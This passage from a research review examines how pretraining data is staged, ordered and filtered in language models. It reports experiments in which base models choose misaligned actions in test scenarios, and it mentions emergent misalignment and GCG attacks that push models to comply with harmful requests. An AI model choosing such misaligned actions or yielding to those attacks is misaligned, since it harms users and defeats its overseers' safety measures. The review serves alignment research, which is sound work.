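The researchers used language models to write millions of such documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, with aligned or misaligned stories making up about 1% of the text. They then gave each base model questions that described a scenario and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The stories covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but the researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

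| Training data | Misaligned answers, questions with stories | Misaligned answers, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned stories added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned stories added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding aligned stories helped much more. Doing both gave about the same result as adding the stories alone. The researchers suggest that a model trained on filtered data learns too little about such situations to recognize the stakes, whereas many of the aligned stories describe an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

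The evidence that misaligned stories do damage is weaker. Each question has two options, so a model choosing at random would give 50% misaligned answers. The rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model became less sure which action to predict, and there was no such rise on the held-out questions. A fall to 6% on those questions is much harder to explain by guessing. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions from writing on AI safety, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble real situations.

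Training on aligned stories still helped after post-training with example answers and preference data. When the researchers also instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned stories. The model trained on misaligned stories did better than the unfiltered one, much as some models trained on 4chan became less toxic after post-training. However, misaligned stories added only late in training caused lasting damage.

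The aligned stories can be added late in training. In a comparison of finished models, those trained with stories throughout gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time. Models that got a tenth as many stories, in a short extra stage at the end of base-model training, did so 15.2% of the time. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

The models trained with stories did somewhat worse on tests of general ability. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the unfiltered model, 45% with stories throughout training and 47% with stories only at the end. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so part of that difference may be chance. The stories also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

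## How data is staged in released models

Developers of open models schedule training text by subject, quality and length. They usually start with trillions of tokens of broad web text, move to a smaller mixture with more mathematics, code, science and question-and-answer text, and finish training the base model on long documents. None of the developers covered below describes a planned, gradual increase in toxic or dangerous text.

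### From web pages to long documents

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B is a typical case. Three quarters of its pretraining text came from web pages. The learning rate rose to its peak over the first 2,000 steps, then fell to a tenth of the peak by the end. A high rate lets a model learn quickly from varied text, but it also makes each batch undo a little of what the model learned from earlier batches.

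Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens from a new mixture. Most developers keep the learning rate low and falling during this stage, so the quirks of any single batch affect the model less.

The last stage extended the context length, which is the number of tokens a model can process at once, from 8,192 to 65,536. Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so developers usually keep sequences short until late in training.

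The table compares Olmo 3 7B with three other models. The figures for Loopie, a model that runs each of its layers twice, come from *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The figures for SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, come from Mo and colleagues, and those for Beam come from Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*.

| Model | Pretraining | Next mixture | Long documents |
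|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion: 76% web, 14% scientific PDFs, 7% code, 3% mathematics pages and research papers | 100 billion: 27% web, 20% code, 19% mathematics, 14% questions and answers, 14% reasoning and instructions, 5% PDFs | 50 billion: 34% long PDFs, 66% from the previous mixture |
| SmolLM2 | 6 trillion: 90% web, 10% code; then two mixtures of 2 trillion, about 75% web with more code and mathematics | 1 trillion: 58% web, 24% code, 14% mathematics, 4% synthetic textbooks | 75 billion: 40% long documents, 60% from the previous mixture |
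| Loopie | 2.28 trillion: filtered web text | 1.26 trillion: 28% instruction-style examples, 22% synthetic science and reasoning, 21% code, 18% synthetic web text, 10% mathematics, 2% ordinary web text | No separate stage |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion: 40% web, 35% code, 24% science and mathematics | 850 billion: 45% code, 30% science and mathematics, 15% general knowledge, 10% retained pretraining text | 100 billion: 50% long documents, 15% synthetic long-document tasks, 35% from earlier stages |

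Loopie's first stage was four passes over about 570 billion tokens, or 2.28 trillion in total, although the paper's overview rounds this up to 3 trillion. Apple's model follows the same outline as the others. According to Mo and colleagues, Apple used 6.3 trillion tokens for pretraining, then 1 trillion with less low-quality web text and more code and mathematics, then 100 billion with longer sequences.

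But the order varies between models. *Olmo 3* notes that Meta extended the context of its Llama 3.1 models before mid-training, Alibaba did so afterwards for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and the developers of GLM 4.5 waited until after fine-tuning on example answers.

### How strongly the later text acts on the model

If the learning rate falls during training and the best text comes last, the model learns from that text in the smallest steps. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues kept Loopie's learning rate constant after the initial warm-up, including during the second mixture.

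Reflection lowered Beam's learning rate to a thousandth of its peak by the end of pretraining. At the start of mid-training, it raised the rate to 5% of that peak, which was 50 times the final pretraining rate. Reflection tested several values and found that this one best balanced learning new material against forgetting old material.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) is an open recipe for preparing models to use tools. It used a constant learning rate of 0.00005 for a smaller model, which favored new skills, and 0.00001 for a larger one, which favored keeping existing abilities.

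Developers also limit forgetting by mixing in text from earlier stages, a practice called replay. Replay makes up 20% of mid-training in the tool-use recipe. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with two mid-training stages. Replay made up 21% of the first stage and about 3% of the second.

A model can do worse on general tests when a later training stage includes too little text like what it saw earlier. In a short trial for Olmo 3's last stage, a mixture with 66% long documents lowered scores on a set of these tests by 2.5 points, while one with 34% lowered them by 0.8. The Allen Institute used the 34% mixture.

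### Why scarce text comes late

A small dataset has little influence if a developer spreads it through trillions of other tokens. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used a language model to rewrite mathematical web pages into CraneMath, a dataset of 5.6 billion tokens. Used once, CraneMath makes up 5.6% of the mid-training mixture, but it would have made up less than 0.1% of the pretraining data. The team would have had to repeat it about 59 times to reach the same share of pretraining, but generally avoids repeating any source more than four to seven times.

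Experimenting with a short stage also takes little compute. To test a new source, the team usually trained an existing model on 5 billion tokens from that source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. It compared the result with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Each run used less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining. The team ran 80 such tests on 25 mathematics sources and kept five of the sources.

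The Allen Institute held back exercises and example conversations partly because they resemble benchmark questions. Even a modest amount can raise test scores sharply and make it hard to judge the other sources in the mixture.

Some text comes late in training only because the developer gets it late. Reflection prepared Beam's pretraining data in its exact training order before the run, but made it possible to change the data not yet used if valuable new data arrived.

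Text seen late in training can have a large effect. Olmo 3 7B's average mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during mid-training, which added less than 2% to the tokens it had trained on. The score then fell to 54.4 during the long-document stage. The rise does not show that placing data late is best, because most of the mathematics data was also new.

Choosing a mixture also involves trade-offs. In a trial run, the Allen Institute used more mathematics, code and reasoning data than in its final mixture and left out question-and-answer and instruction data. The trial run scored higher than the final mixture in mathematics (60.8 versus 57.3) but lower on multiple-choice questions outside science and mathematics (69.6 versus 77.4).

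### What changes from stage to stage

Developers change several properties of the text at once. In Olmo 3, web pages fell from 76% of the text to 27%, and more than half of the mid-training mixture came from datasets that the Allen Institute labels synthetic. The quality threshold for Common Crawl pages rose too, from the top 60% in each topic to the top 10%.

The mix of subjects can keep changing during mid-training. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters and three mid-training stages, with context lengths of about 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. Between the first and last stages, the share of text chosen for general knowledge rose from 10.5% to 14.2%, and the share of tool-use records rose from 1.5% to 3.3%. Code and mathematics each stayed near 20%, while replay fell from 13% to 9%.

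Longer documents do not help in every mixture. When the developers of the coding model Mellum2 added Olmo 3's long-document data to their own, scores on a long-context test fell by two to three points at every length they measured (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). They saw essentially no improvement after about 30 billion tokens of such training, whereas the Allen Institute found that longer training helped.

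Developers also change the format of the data. For Olmo 3, they used a language model to turn Reddit threads from academic forums into multiple-choice questions. Like the rewriting in Nemotron-CC, this can remove insults even if the developer only aims to improve exam results.

### Whether any schedule adds harmful text gradually

The schedules for Olmo 3, Beam, Loopie, ZGCM-1 and Step 3.5 Flash specify subjects, sources, sequence lengths or quality. None specifies a toxicity or danger score that should rise over time, or a stage in which the model is first trained on abusive text or weapons knowledge. The survey by Mo and colleagues also describes no such plan for any model it covers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published comparable schedules for their latest models, so their practice could differ.

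The published schedules probably reduce the share of toxic text as training progresses, because they reduce the share of ordinary web pages. If 4% of the web text in each of Olmo 3's first two stages were toxic and all other text were clean, toxic text would fall from about 3% of the pretraining mix to about 1% of the mid-training mix. The actual drop could be larger or smaller, because nobody has published a measurement of toxicity in the two mixes.

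Dangerous technical knowledge could become more common, as it did slightly in the later data of O'Brien and colleagues. Beam's mid-training emphasises specialised and underrepresented technical subjects. Reflection also turned derivations in research papers into exercises that include intermediate steps the papers omit. This should improve a model's scientific reasoning in general, which is the purpose Reflection describes, but if a paper had dangerous uses, the exercise could also be more useful to an attacker than the original. Reflection does not mention introducing hazardous material in stages.

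### Whether developers filter mid-training data again

Mid-training data has often been filtered at earlier stages, but few developers describe a new check for harmful content. The web pages kept for Olmo 3's mid-training had already passed a filter that removed adult sites by web address. The scientific PDFs had passed a privacy filter, which removed documents such as bank statements but kept the names and workplaces printed in research papers. The main text of *Olmo 3* also describes selecting mid-training data by quality and searching it for benchmark questions, but it describes no toxicity classifier for this stage.

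The Allen Institute searched for benchmark questions mainly in the data for the later training stages, because earlier research suggests that models memorise text most strongly near the end of training. Models could also memorise a harmful page more strongly if it gets through the filters into those later stages.

Selecting pages by quality does not necessarily exclude adult pages. Olmo 3 ranks adult pages only against one another, so the best-scoring tenth of those that passed the address filter appear to have been eligible for mid-training.

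Beam's pretraining had filters for sexual content and personal data. For mid-training, Reflection describes checks for errors, corrupted text, repetition and faulty formatting. It also checked rewritten science texts for "unwanted behaviors" but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether these include anything harmful.

Gao and colleagues describe filters in Loopie's second mixture for quality but not for harm. The ZGCM-1 team judged its mid-training reasoning data by whether each problem was complete, had evidence for its answer and was useful for teaching reasoning. The team mentions safety as a criterion only for the example answers used in post-training.

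Mo and colleagues list low toxicity among the criteria for web data used late in training, but they attribute the criteria to a group of models without saying which developer measured toxicity or how. SmolLM2 is in that group, and its late web text came from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, whose main classifiers score quality rather than toxicity. Two other models in the survey, MiniCPM and Zamba, used C4 in their later mixtures, and C4 had already been filtered with a list of banned words.

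*FlexOlmo* (2025) gives a clearer example of content filtering for a late stage of training. It excluded adult posts and forums from Reddit data, as Dolma did, then kept 151 academic forums. It tested a rewritten version of this data, mixed equally with web text, while lowering the learning rate to zero. The data resembles Olmo 3's multiple-choice questions, but the main text of *Olmo 3* does not mention the same exclusions.

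Filters for web pages also do not cover the text that language models write for mid-training. That text depends on the source material, the instructions and the model that wrote it, so a developer would need to check the finished text too.

### How staging differs from a strict curriculum

In a strict curriculum, a developer scores each document by difficulty and trains the model on the documents in that order. Most released models are trained with only the coarse version Liu and colleagues describe, in which the data mixture changes a few times during training. Within each of the three phases in *Think Twice*, for example, an easy document can come after a hard one.

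Reflection fixed the position of every sequence in Beam's pretraining data, but it chose the positions by shuffling, so the order was not a curriculum. It also cut long documents into pieces and scattered them, because one long document could otherwise dominate several batches in a row and disturb training.

Developers can also select text by difficulty without putting it in order of difficulty. For some of Beam's mid-training exercises, Reflection had a version of the model attempt each problem several times, then chose problems that were challenging but solvable for it.

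ZGCM-1 comes closest to a strict curriculum. For the first 0.99 trillion tokens of pretraining, its developers ordered general text from simple to complex wording, after removing the most extreme documents, which were usually corrupted. They mixed in code and mathematics separately because wording is a poor guide to how hard a program or proof is. The remaining 3.2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 600 billion of mid-training were not sorted this way, so the sorted stage made up about a fifth of the base model's training. In the team's own comparison, sorting gave better predictions of code and mathematics but slightly worse predictions of general text.

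Sorting by wording could also change when harmful text appears in training, although the ZGCM-1 team doesn't discuss this. Insults in everyday words would tend to come early, and a virology paper full of rare terms would come late.

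## Experiments on ordering and staging training text

Training a small language model on easy text first often makes it learn faster at the start, but the advantage is usually small by the end of training. The result depends on how researchers define "easy", the size of the model and the learning rate, which in most schedules is lowest when the model sees the text saved for last. The experiments below order text by how hard it is to learn or how well written it is, not by how harmful it is.

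### Easy examples first

The idea comes from education. Schools teach simple concepts before the complex ones that build on them, and Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, proposed training neural networks in a similar way. They define a curriculum as a series of stages, each with its own mixture of training examples. Every example has a weight between 0 and 1 that affects how often the network sees it:

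chance of drawing an example ∝ its weight at that stage × its share of the full training data

The mixture of training examples must become more varied at each stage, and each example's weight may rise but never fall. By the end, every weight is 1 and the network trains on the full data. Under this definition, easy examples stay in the mixture after harder ones are added. Many later studies instead sort documents by difficulty, so the model stops seeing easier documents once it moves on to harder ones.

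In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained networks to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The easy examples were squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The networks did best when they spent the first half of the available training time on these easy shapes. Networks that trained on the easy and harder shapes together from the start made significantly more errors, so the benefit did not come only from seeing extra examples.

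Another experiment used an early language model that ranked candidates for the last word of five-word passages from Wikipedia. The first training pass covered only passages made up of the 5,000 most common words, and each later pass added the next 5,000 words, up to 20,000. The average logarithm of the right word's rank was 2.78 with this curriculum and 2.83 without it. The model therefore typically ranked the right word about 16th out of 20,000 instead of 17th. The improvement was statistically significant but small.

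### Difficulty scores and pacing rules

A curriculum needs a difficulty score, which ranks the documents, and a pacing rule, which sets how quickly harder documents enter training. Suppose a developer scores six documents by average words per sentence: a bedtime story (6), a recipe (8), a match report (14), a news article (18), an encyclopedia entry (22) and a court judgment (35). Training has three stages, each with room for two documents.

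| Schedule | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | News article, bedtime story | Court judgment, match report | Recipe, encyclopedia entry |
| Sorted | Bedtime story, recipe | Match report, news article | Encyclopedia entry, court judgment |
| Gradually widening | Recipe, bedtime story | News article, bedtime story | Court judgment, recipe |

The widening schedule draws at random from the two easiest documents, then from the easiest four, then from all six. In this example, it used two documents twice and left out the match report and the encyclopedia entry. On average, it would use each of the two easiest documents about 1.8 times per run and each of the two hardest about 0.3 times. If it produced a better model than random order did, the extra easy text might be the reason, not the order.

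### Sorting text by difficulty

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of difficulty scores. They trained over 200 models, mainly with 500 million parameters and on 10 billion tokens of web text. The six scores were a document's length, compressibility, variety of vocabulary, readability, number of tokens per word, and perplexity according to another model.

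Sorting the text strictly by any score except readability gave the model an early lead, which lasted until about 4 billion tokens. By the end, most models trained on sorted text matched or slightly outperformed the one trained on shuffled text. Sorting by vocabulary worked best, with a peak score 1.8% higher than the shuffled-text model's after 17.9% fewer steps. Sorting by perplexity helped early but hurt later, probably because text that another model predicts very poorly is often garbled.

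Zhang and colleagues also divided the text into ten groups by difficulty and tried different pacing rules. One rule gave every group the same number of tokens, while another gave the hardest group about a quarter of the tokens and the easiest less than 1%. No rule was best for every score. Across the experiments, they report that curricula matched the shuffled model's performance in 18% to 45% fewer steps, although the model with the 45% reduction reached only 99.5% of that performance.

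The largest lasting gains came from using a curriculum as a warm-up. One model trained on 10 billion tokens sorted by vocabulary, then on another 10 billion in random order. It finished 2.6% ahead of a model trained in random order throughout. The lead was 3.5% when the second stage started from the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) of the sorted stage instead of the last. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the gain from a warm-up was about 3.1%. ZGCM-1 likewise trained on sorted text only at the start.

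Some of the benefit came from which documents the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues took the text that a model trained on sorted data had processed before its performance peaked, shuffled it, and trained a new model on it. The new model did better than one trained on ordinary shuffled data but worse than the one trained on sorted data, so the order helped too.

Longer training reveals a different effect. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, on 300 billion tokens. They sorted the text by the age at which people usually learn its words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of its verbs. To measure training stability, they compared how much the gradient varied between batches with its average size:

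gradient noise = total variance of the gradient ÷ squared length of the average gradient

Random order gave noisier gradients in models of 14 to 70 million parameters. In models of up to 160 million, it also led the output layer, which turns activations into predictions, to deteriorate late in training. The loss on random text improved at first and then worsened, while the sorted models largely avoided the problem. The differences had mostly disappeared at 410 million parameters, and they were also small in a more limited test at one billion. In runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens, the orders looked similar at every size.

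Greater stability came with higher accuracy on some tests and lower accuracy on others. Sorting by verb variety raised average accuracy on one kind of "wh-" question by about 9 points, but sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least five" by about 14 points. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety ordering for a small model, the model lost much of its accuracy advantage.

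### Changing the difficulty but not the subject

Difficulty scores tend to separate texts by subject as well as by writing style. A court judgment, for example, has long sentences but is also about law. Roque and Velasco (2025), in *Beyond Repetition*, dealt with this by using both the original paragraphs from 2 billion tokens of educational web text and versions simplified by a language model, so the easy and hard texts covered the same subjects.

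They trained models of 124 million and 256 million parameters on four schedules, then fine-tuned each model for five language tasks. The table shows the average scores after fine-tuning on the full set of examples and on a much smaller set.

| Pretraining schedule | 124M, full set | 124M, small set | 256M, full set | 256M, small set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text twice | 70.9 | 64.4 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
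| Original and simplified text mixed | 71.1 | 64.8 | 75.7 | 66.9 |
| Simplified, then original | 71.4 | 65.2 | 75.3 | 65.6 |
| Original, then simplified | 71.1 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 64.8 |

The smaller model did slightly better when it saw simplified text first, and the larger one did slightly better with a mixture. Roque and Velasco suggest that order matters less as models grow. However, the smaller model's scores differ by less than a point, and each schedule appears to have had only one pretraining run.

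Results were also less consistent in tests without fine-tuning. On common-sense questions, the larger model averaged 35.5% with simplified text first and 35.0% with the mixture. The smaller model tracked objects in a story best when the simplified text came last, scoring 36.9%, compared with 31.7% when it came first.

### The learning rate changes what order means

A falling learning rate weakens the effect of text that comes late, which is why Loopie's developers kept their rate constant. In the six-document example, suppose the rate falls steadily from 6 units to 1. If the gradients are the same size, sorted order gives the bedtime story a step six times as large as the court judgment's. The last position is therefore the worst one for the judgment if the model could learn the most from it.

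In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025), Luo, Sun and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web pages, sorted from lowest to highest quality by DCLM's quality score. With a constant learning rate, sorting gave a clearly lower loss than shuffling. The advantage shrank as they made the learning rate fall further or over a longer period.

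The standard schedules in these experiments lowered the learning rate to one three-hundredth of its peak. Other runs kept the rate constant and averaged the parameters of the last six checkpoints. Averaging smooths out random movements, as a falling rate does, but still lets the model take large steps on the best text. The table gives average scores on eight tests.

| Learning rate | Shuffled text | Text sorted by rising quality |
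|---|---|---|
| Falls gradually throughout training | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Stays constant, then falls | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Stays constant, with checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Training on sorted text with averaging beat the best model trained on shuffled text by only 0.39 points. The gain was larger, at 1.20 points, when training had two stages and most of the high-quality text came in the second. Combining sorting and averaging with a mild decay in the learning rate, to about a third of its peak, raised the average score by 1.64 points over shuffled text with a standard schedule.

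In the two-stage run, it helped to sort the lower-quality text in the first stage as well. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model may then forget some of the toxic text that got through the filters, because better text follows it. They did not measure toxicity to test this.

A small test in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) suggests the same. The developers gave a 0.1-billion-parameter model more curated text in the last 10% of training. This helped when the learning rate had stayed high until that point, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling throughout. They suspect that a model needs time to adjust to a new mixture, and that in the second case the learning rate was already too low for it to adjust.

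### When to introduce specialised text

The same problem affects mid-training. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 training runs that tested when to introduce a limited supply of mathematics. The main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion tokens, 10% to 48% of them mathematics.

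The researchers could save all the mathematics for a final stage or introduce it earlier, mixed with web text. With a fixed supply, the share of mathematics in the mixture determines when it has to start:

starting point = 1 − (mathematics as a share of all 21 billion tokens ÷ mathematics as a share of the mixture)

If mathematics makes up 10% of the training tokens and all of it is saved for the final stage, that stage starts 90% of the way through training if it is pure mathematics, or 80% of the way through if it is half mathematics.

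Changing the learning-rate schedule reversed the ranking of the same text schedules. Introducing mathematics earlier in a mixture gave the lowest loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the 21 billion tokens, but a final stage of pure mathematics was best when the rate was constant.

Results were best when the learning rate stayed high as the mathematics was introduced and fell near the end of training. For the main model with a fixed mixture, the best decay tested covered the last 40% of the period containing mathematics. If that period began 80% of the way through training, the rate would start to fall at 92%. The same general pattern held for a larger, 3-billion-parameter model and in a test that replaced mathematics with code.

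The best place for valuable text may be before the very end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports placing the same high-quality text in a different tenth of training for each model. When the learning rate dropped in sudden steps, the best place could be well before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that models whose learning rate fell to zero were best at predicting text they had seen slightly before the final part of training.

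### When a separate stage helps

Liu and colleagues found that mid-training is most useful for subjects that differ greatly from ordinary web text. They trained Pythia models of 70 million to one billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, replacing some of the web text with specialised text partway through. They then fine-tuned the models on several tasks.

For the largest model, making code 20% of the mixture lowered the post-fine-tuning loss on Python programs from 2.174 to 1.888. Adding mathematics lowered the loss on school mathematics problems from 0.942 to 0.851. Adding general instructions, questions and answers, or better web pages made almost no difference on any task. The gains were largest when the specialised text's token frequencies were closer than the web text's to those of the final task. Liu and colleagues therefore describe mid-training as a bridge between web text and the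 final task.

Keeping some web text also worked better than switching entirely to specialised text. In the 160-million-parameter model, the loss on Python was 2.314 without mid-training, 2.134 with the mixture and 2.219 after a complete switch to code. The complete switch also made the model worse at predicting web text. The mixture began after 12.6 billion tokens and the switch after 83 billion. The switched model trained on about twice as much code, but later and at a lower learning rate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of keeping web text from that of starting early.

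Liu and colleagues also tested different starting points and shares of code on their two smaller models. A mixture with 80% code gave the best results when it started early, but did worse than one with 10% code when it started after 105 billion tokens. They suggest that models become less able to adapt as training goes on. But the learning rate was also falling, so the model may have had too little time at a high rate to adjust. Repeating the test with a constant rate would help distinguish these explanations.

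### When a model loses its grip on easy examples

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer another reason why a curriculum can fail. Their experiments concern fine-tuning in post-training, not pretraining. They taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve Sudoku puzzles, mathematics problems and programming tasks. The table gives its accuracy with different schedules:

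| Schedule | Sudoku | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.4% | 35.3% | 60.7% |
| Easy to hard | 20.5% | 35.0% | 58.0% |
| Easy to hard, half replaced by random examples | 19.0% | 39.0% | 58.2% |
| Adjusted during training | 23.1% | 42.8% | 61.9% |

By the last stage of a sorted curriculum, the model trains only on the hardest examples. Whether it stays good at easy ones depends on how much the two have in common. Ding and Ye measure this with the gradients *g* for each level of difficulty:

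relative transfer from hard to easy = (*g* for easy · *g* for hard) ÷ (*g* for easy · *g* for easy)

A value of 0.8 means that a small training step on hard examples should improve performance on easy ones 80% as much as a step on the easy examples would. A negative value means that the step on hard examples should make performance on easy ones worse.

Transfer from hard to easy problems was strong for Sudoku and much weaker for mathematics and programming. This fits the finding that plain easy-to-hard order beat both other fixed schedules only on Sudoku. The adjusted schedule used the transfer measurements to bring back difficulty levels that the current examples did little to support, and it did best on all three tasks. If the same applies to pretraining, a model trained last on court judgments would keep its skill with recipes only if legal writing exercised some of the same abilities.

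*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that neither easiest-first nor hardest-first order was always better in post-training. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 mathematics problems. With difficulty measured by number of reasoning steps, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.9% on GSM8K when trained on the hardest problems first, 60.4% with the easiest first and 62.5% with the problems shuffled. On the harder MATH test, it scored 21.9% with the easiest first and 20.3% with the hardest first, but each test had only 512 questions, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

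### Why the results disagree

Studies of curricula often rank the same text differently, since a long document can use simple words and a short one can be nearly unreadable. Luo and colleagues sort by quality, so their "curriculum" does not necessarily go from easy to hard. In Elgaar and Amiri's data, computer code and specialised vocabulary tended to rank as easy, while the text ranked as hard included keyword lists and lists of verbs. Their scores did correlate with how difficult the text was for trained models to predict, but that isn't the same as how difficult it would be for a person to read.

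Sorting also changes when the model sees each source. Elgaar and Amiri's word-frequency order put more code and Stack Exchange posts early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. They used the same documents in every run but could not tell whether a model benefited from the order of difficulty or the order of subjects. *Puro-2B* (2026) avoided much of this problem by sorting text within each source and keeping the planned mixture of sources. It combined this order with checkpoint averaging, as Luo and colleagues recommend.

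Comparisons of training order can also mislead when the total amounts of easy and hard text differ. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) controls for this by comparing each curriculum with a fixed mixture that has the same total amount of text at each difficulty level. Going from easy to hard still improved performance on the hardest level, while going from hard to easy often reduced it. The result also depended on how quickly the curriculum moved between levels.

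Differences between the models are another source of disagreement. Most had well under a billion parameters, and Elgaar and Amiri's results suggest that some benefits of ordering disappear before models reach that size. Zhang and colleagues still found gains at 3 billion parameters, but they trained on only 40 billion tokens with a fixed learning rate. *Level Up* (2026) notes that several curricula failed to beat ordinary training in the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. It adds that detailed studies mainly find benefits when data is scarce or noisy. Developers of large models filter out much of the noise and have trillions of tokens, so they may have less to gain from sorting individual documents than these experiments suggest.

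## Experiments on when harmful material enters training

Only a few experiments test when to introduce harmful material, as opposed to difficult material, during training. In the most direct one, small models were usually safest when they were trained first on safe text, with rewritten or labelled harmful material added after 20% to 60% of pretraining. In another, a short run of safety text at the end of pretraining helped models keep refusing harmful requests, but the same text placed slightly earlier did not. Both experiments changed the text abruptly, and no published study appears to have raised the share of harmful text gradually within a pretraining run.

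### A single switch from safe text

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, programming questions and synthetic textbooks. All five researchers had worked on *Safety Pretraining*, and they reused its rewritten pages, refusal dialogues, moral-education articles and marker token. Each model began with text rated safe, then switched to a mixture that included this new material. The models differed in when they switched:

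| Start of the new material | Safe-only text | Mixture with the new material |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion tokens |
| 20% | 120 billion tokens | 480 billion tokens |
| 60% | 360 billion tokens | 240 billion tokens |
| 100% (never) | 600 billion tokens | None |

The researchers ran the experiment with and without the marker. In both versions, a model with a 20% start would see nothing of the invented post about bank fraud for the first 120 billion tokens. Without the marker, it would then read a rewritten account of how the fraud works, or a dialogue in which an assistant refuses to help with it, but never the post itself. With the marker, it would also read the original wording, with markers scattered through it. Only the version with the marker therefore tests when a model should see harmful text, since the other version contains only safe text about harmful subjects.

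### Which start was safest

Sam and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, after training on example answers that included refusals, and after a further training pass over the GSM8K mathematics problems. They also attacked the models with GCG, the automated search for text that makes a model comply. In ordinary sampling, the program picks each token at random from the ten most likely. Models trained with the marker could also generate answers with SafeBeam, the search that drops partial answers likely to lead to the marker. The table shows which start gave the safest model.

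| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After example answers | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| GCG attacks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base models trained only on safe text were the most likely to continue a harmful prompt in a harmful way. The timing of harmful material in training made the clearest difference after mathematics training.

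Starting early gave better results with SafeBeam, but GCG attacks were an exception. Models that switched at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks significantly better than models that had seen the new material from the beginning, a result the researchers call surprising. Choosing a start time based on the other tests would therefore have left a model more vulnerable to GCG.

An early start did not make the models noticeably less capable. Average accuracy on seven general tests was 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% for safe-only training. With ordinary sampling, models with an early start also answered harmless requests slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused these requests slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

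The researchers also trained linear probes to tell safe web pages from unsafe ones using the models' final-layer activations. Without the marker, an earlier start made the pages slightly easier to separate. With the marker, the effect was stronger, and a start at 0% gave the best separation. This helps explain the SafeBeam results, because the search works only if the model can detect where a passage is heading. But under ordinary sampling, the models that separated harmful text best did not avoid it most often.

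### Timing or amount

A model that starts reading the new material earlier also reads more of it. If the mixture stays the same after the switch, a model that starts 20% of the way through training reads 80% as much of the material as one that starts at 0%, and a model that starts at 60% reads 40% as much. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hold the amount constant. They reply that if more material always made a model safer, the model that started at 0% would have done best on every test, and it did not.

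This reply rules out the simplest version of the objection, but there may be a best amount of such text as well as a best time to introduce it. The 20% model could have done well because it was trained on somewhat less of the material, regardless of when. The reply also does not apply to the probes or to most of the SafeBeam tests, where the earliest start did best and a larger amount of marked text would explain the result equally well.

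A fairer comparison would give every model the same number of new tokens. For example, 30 billion tokens would make up 5% of the text for a model that starts reading them at the beginning of training, 6.25% of the remaining text for one that starts 20% of the way through, and 12.5% for one that starts at 60%. Models that start later would then read the material at a higher concentration, so researchers would also need to test whether concentration matters.

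The study covers one model size and one training recipe, and each schedule appears to have had only one pretraining run. The error ranges on the safety results come from sampling answers repeatedly, so they don't measure how much the results would vary across repeated training runs. Repeating the runs would be expensive because each one used 32 high-end processors for about a week.

### The last 500 million tokens

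Every model that switched to the new material trained on it until the end of pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether early exposure alone would have been enough. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested the end of pretraining separately. They took a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, saved after 49 billion tokens of training. They then trained six versions of it, each on 500 million more tokens from a single source.

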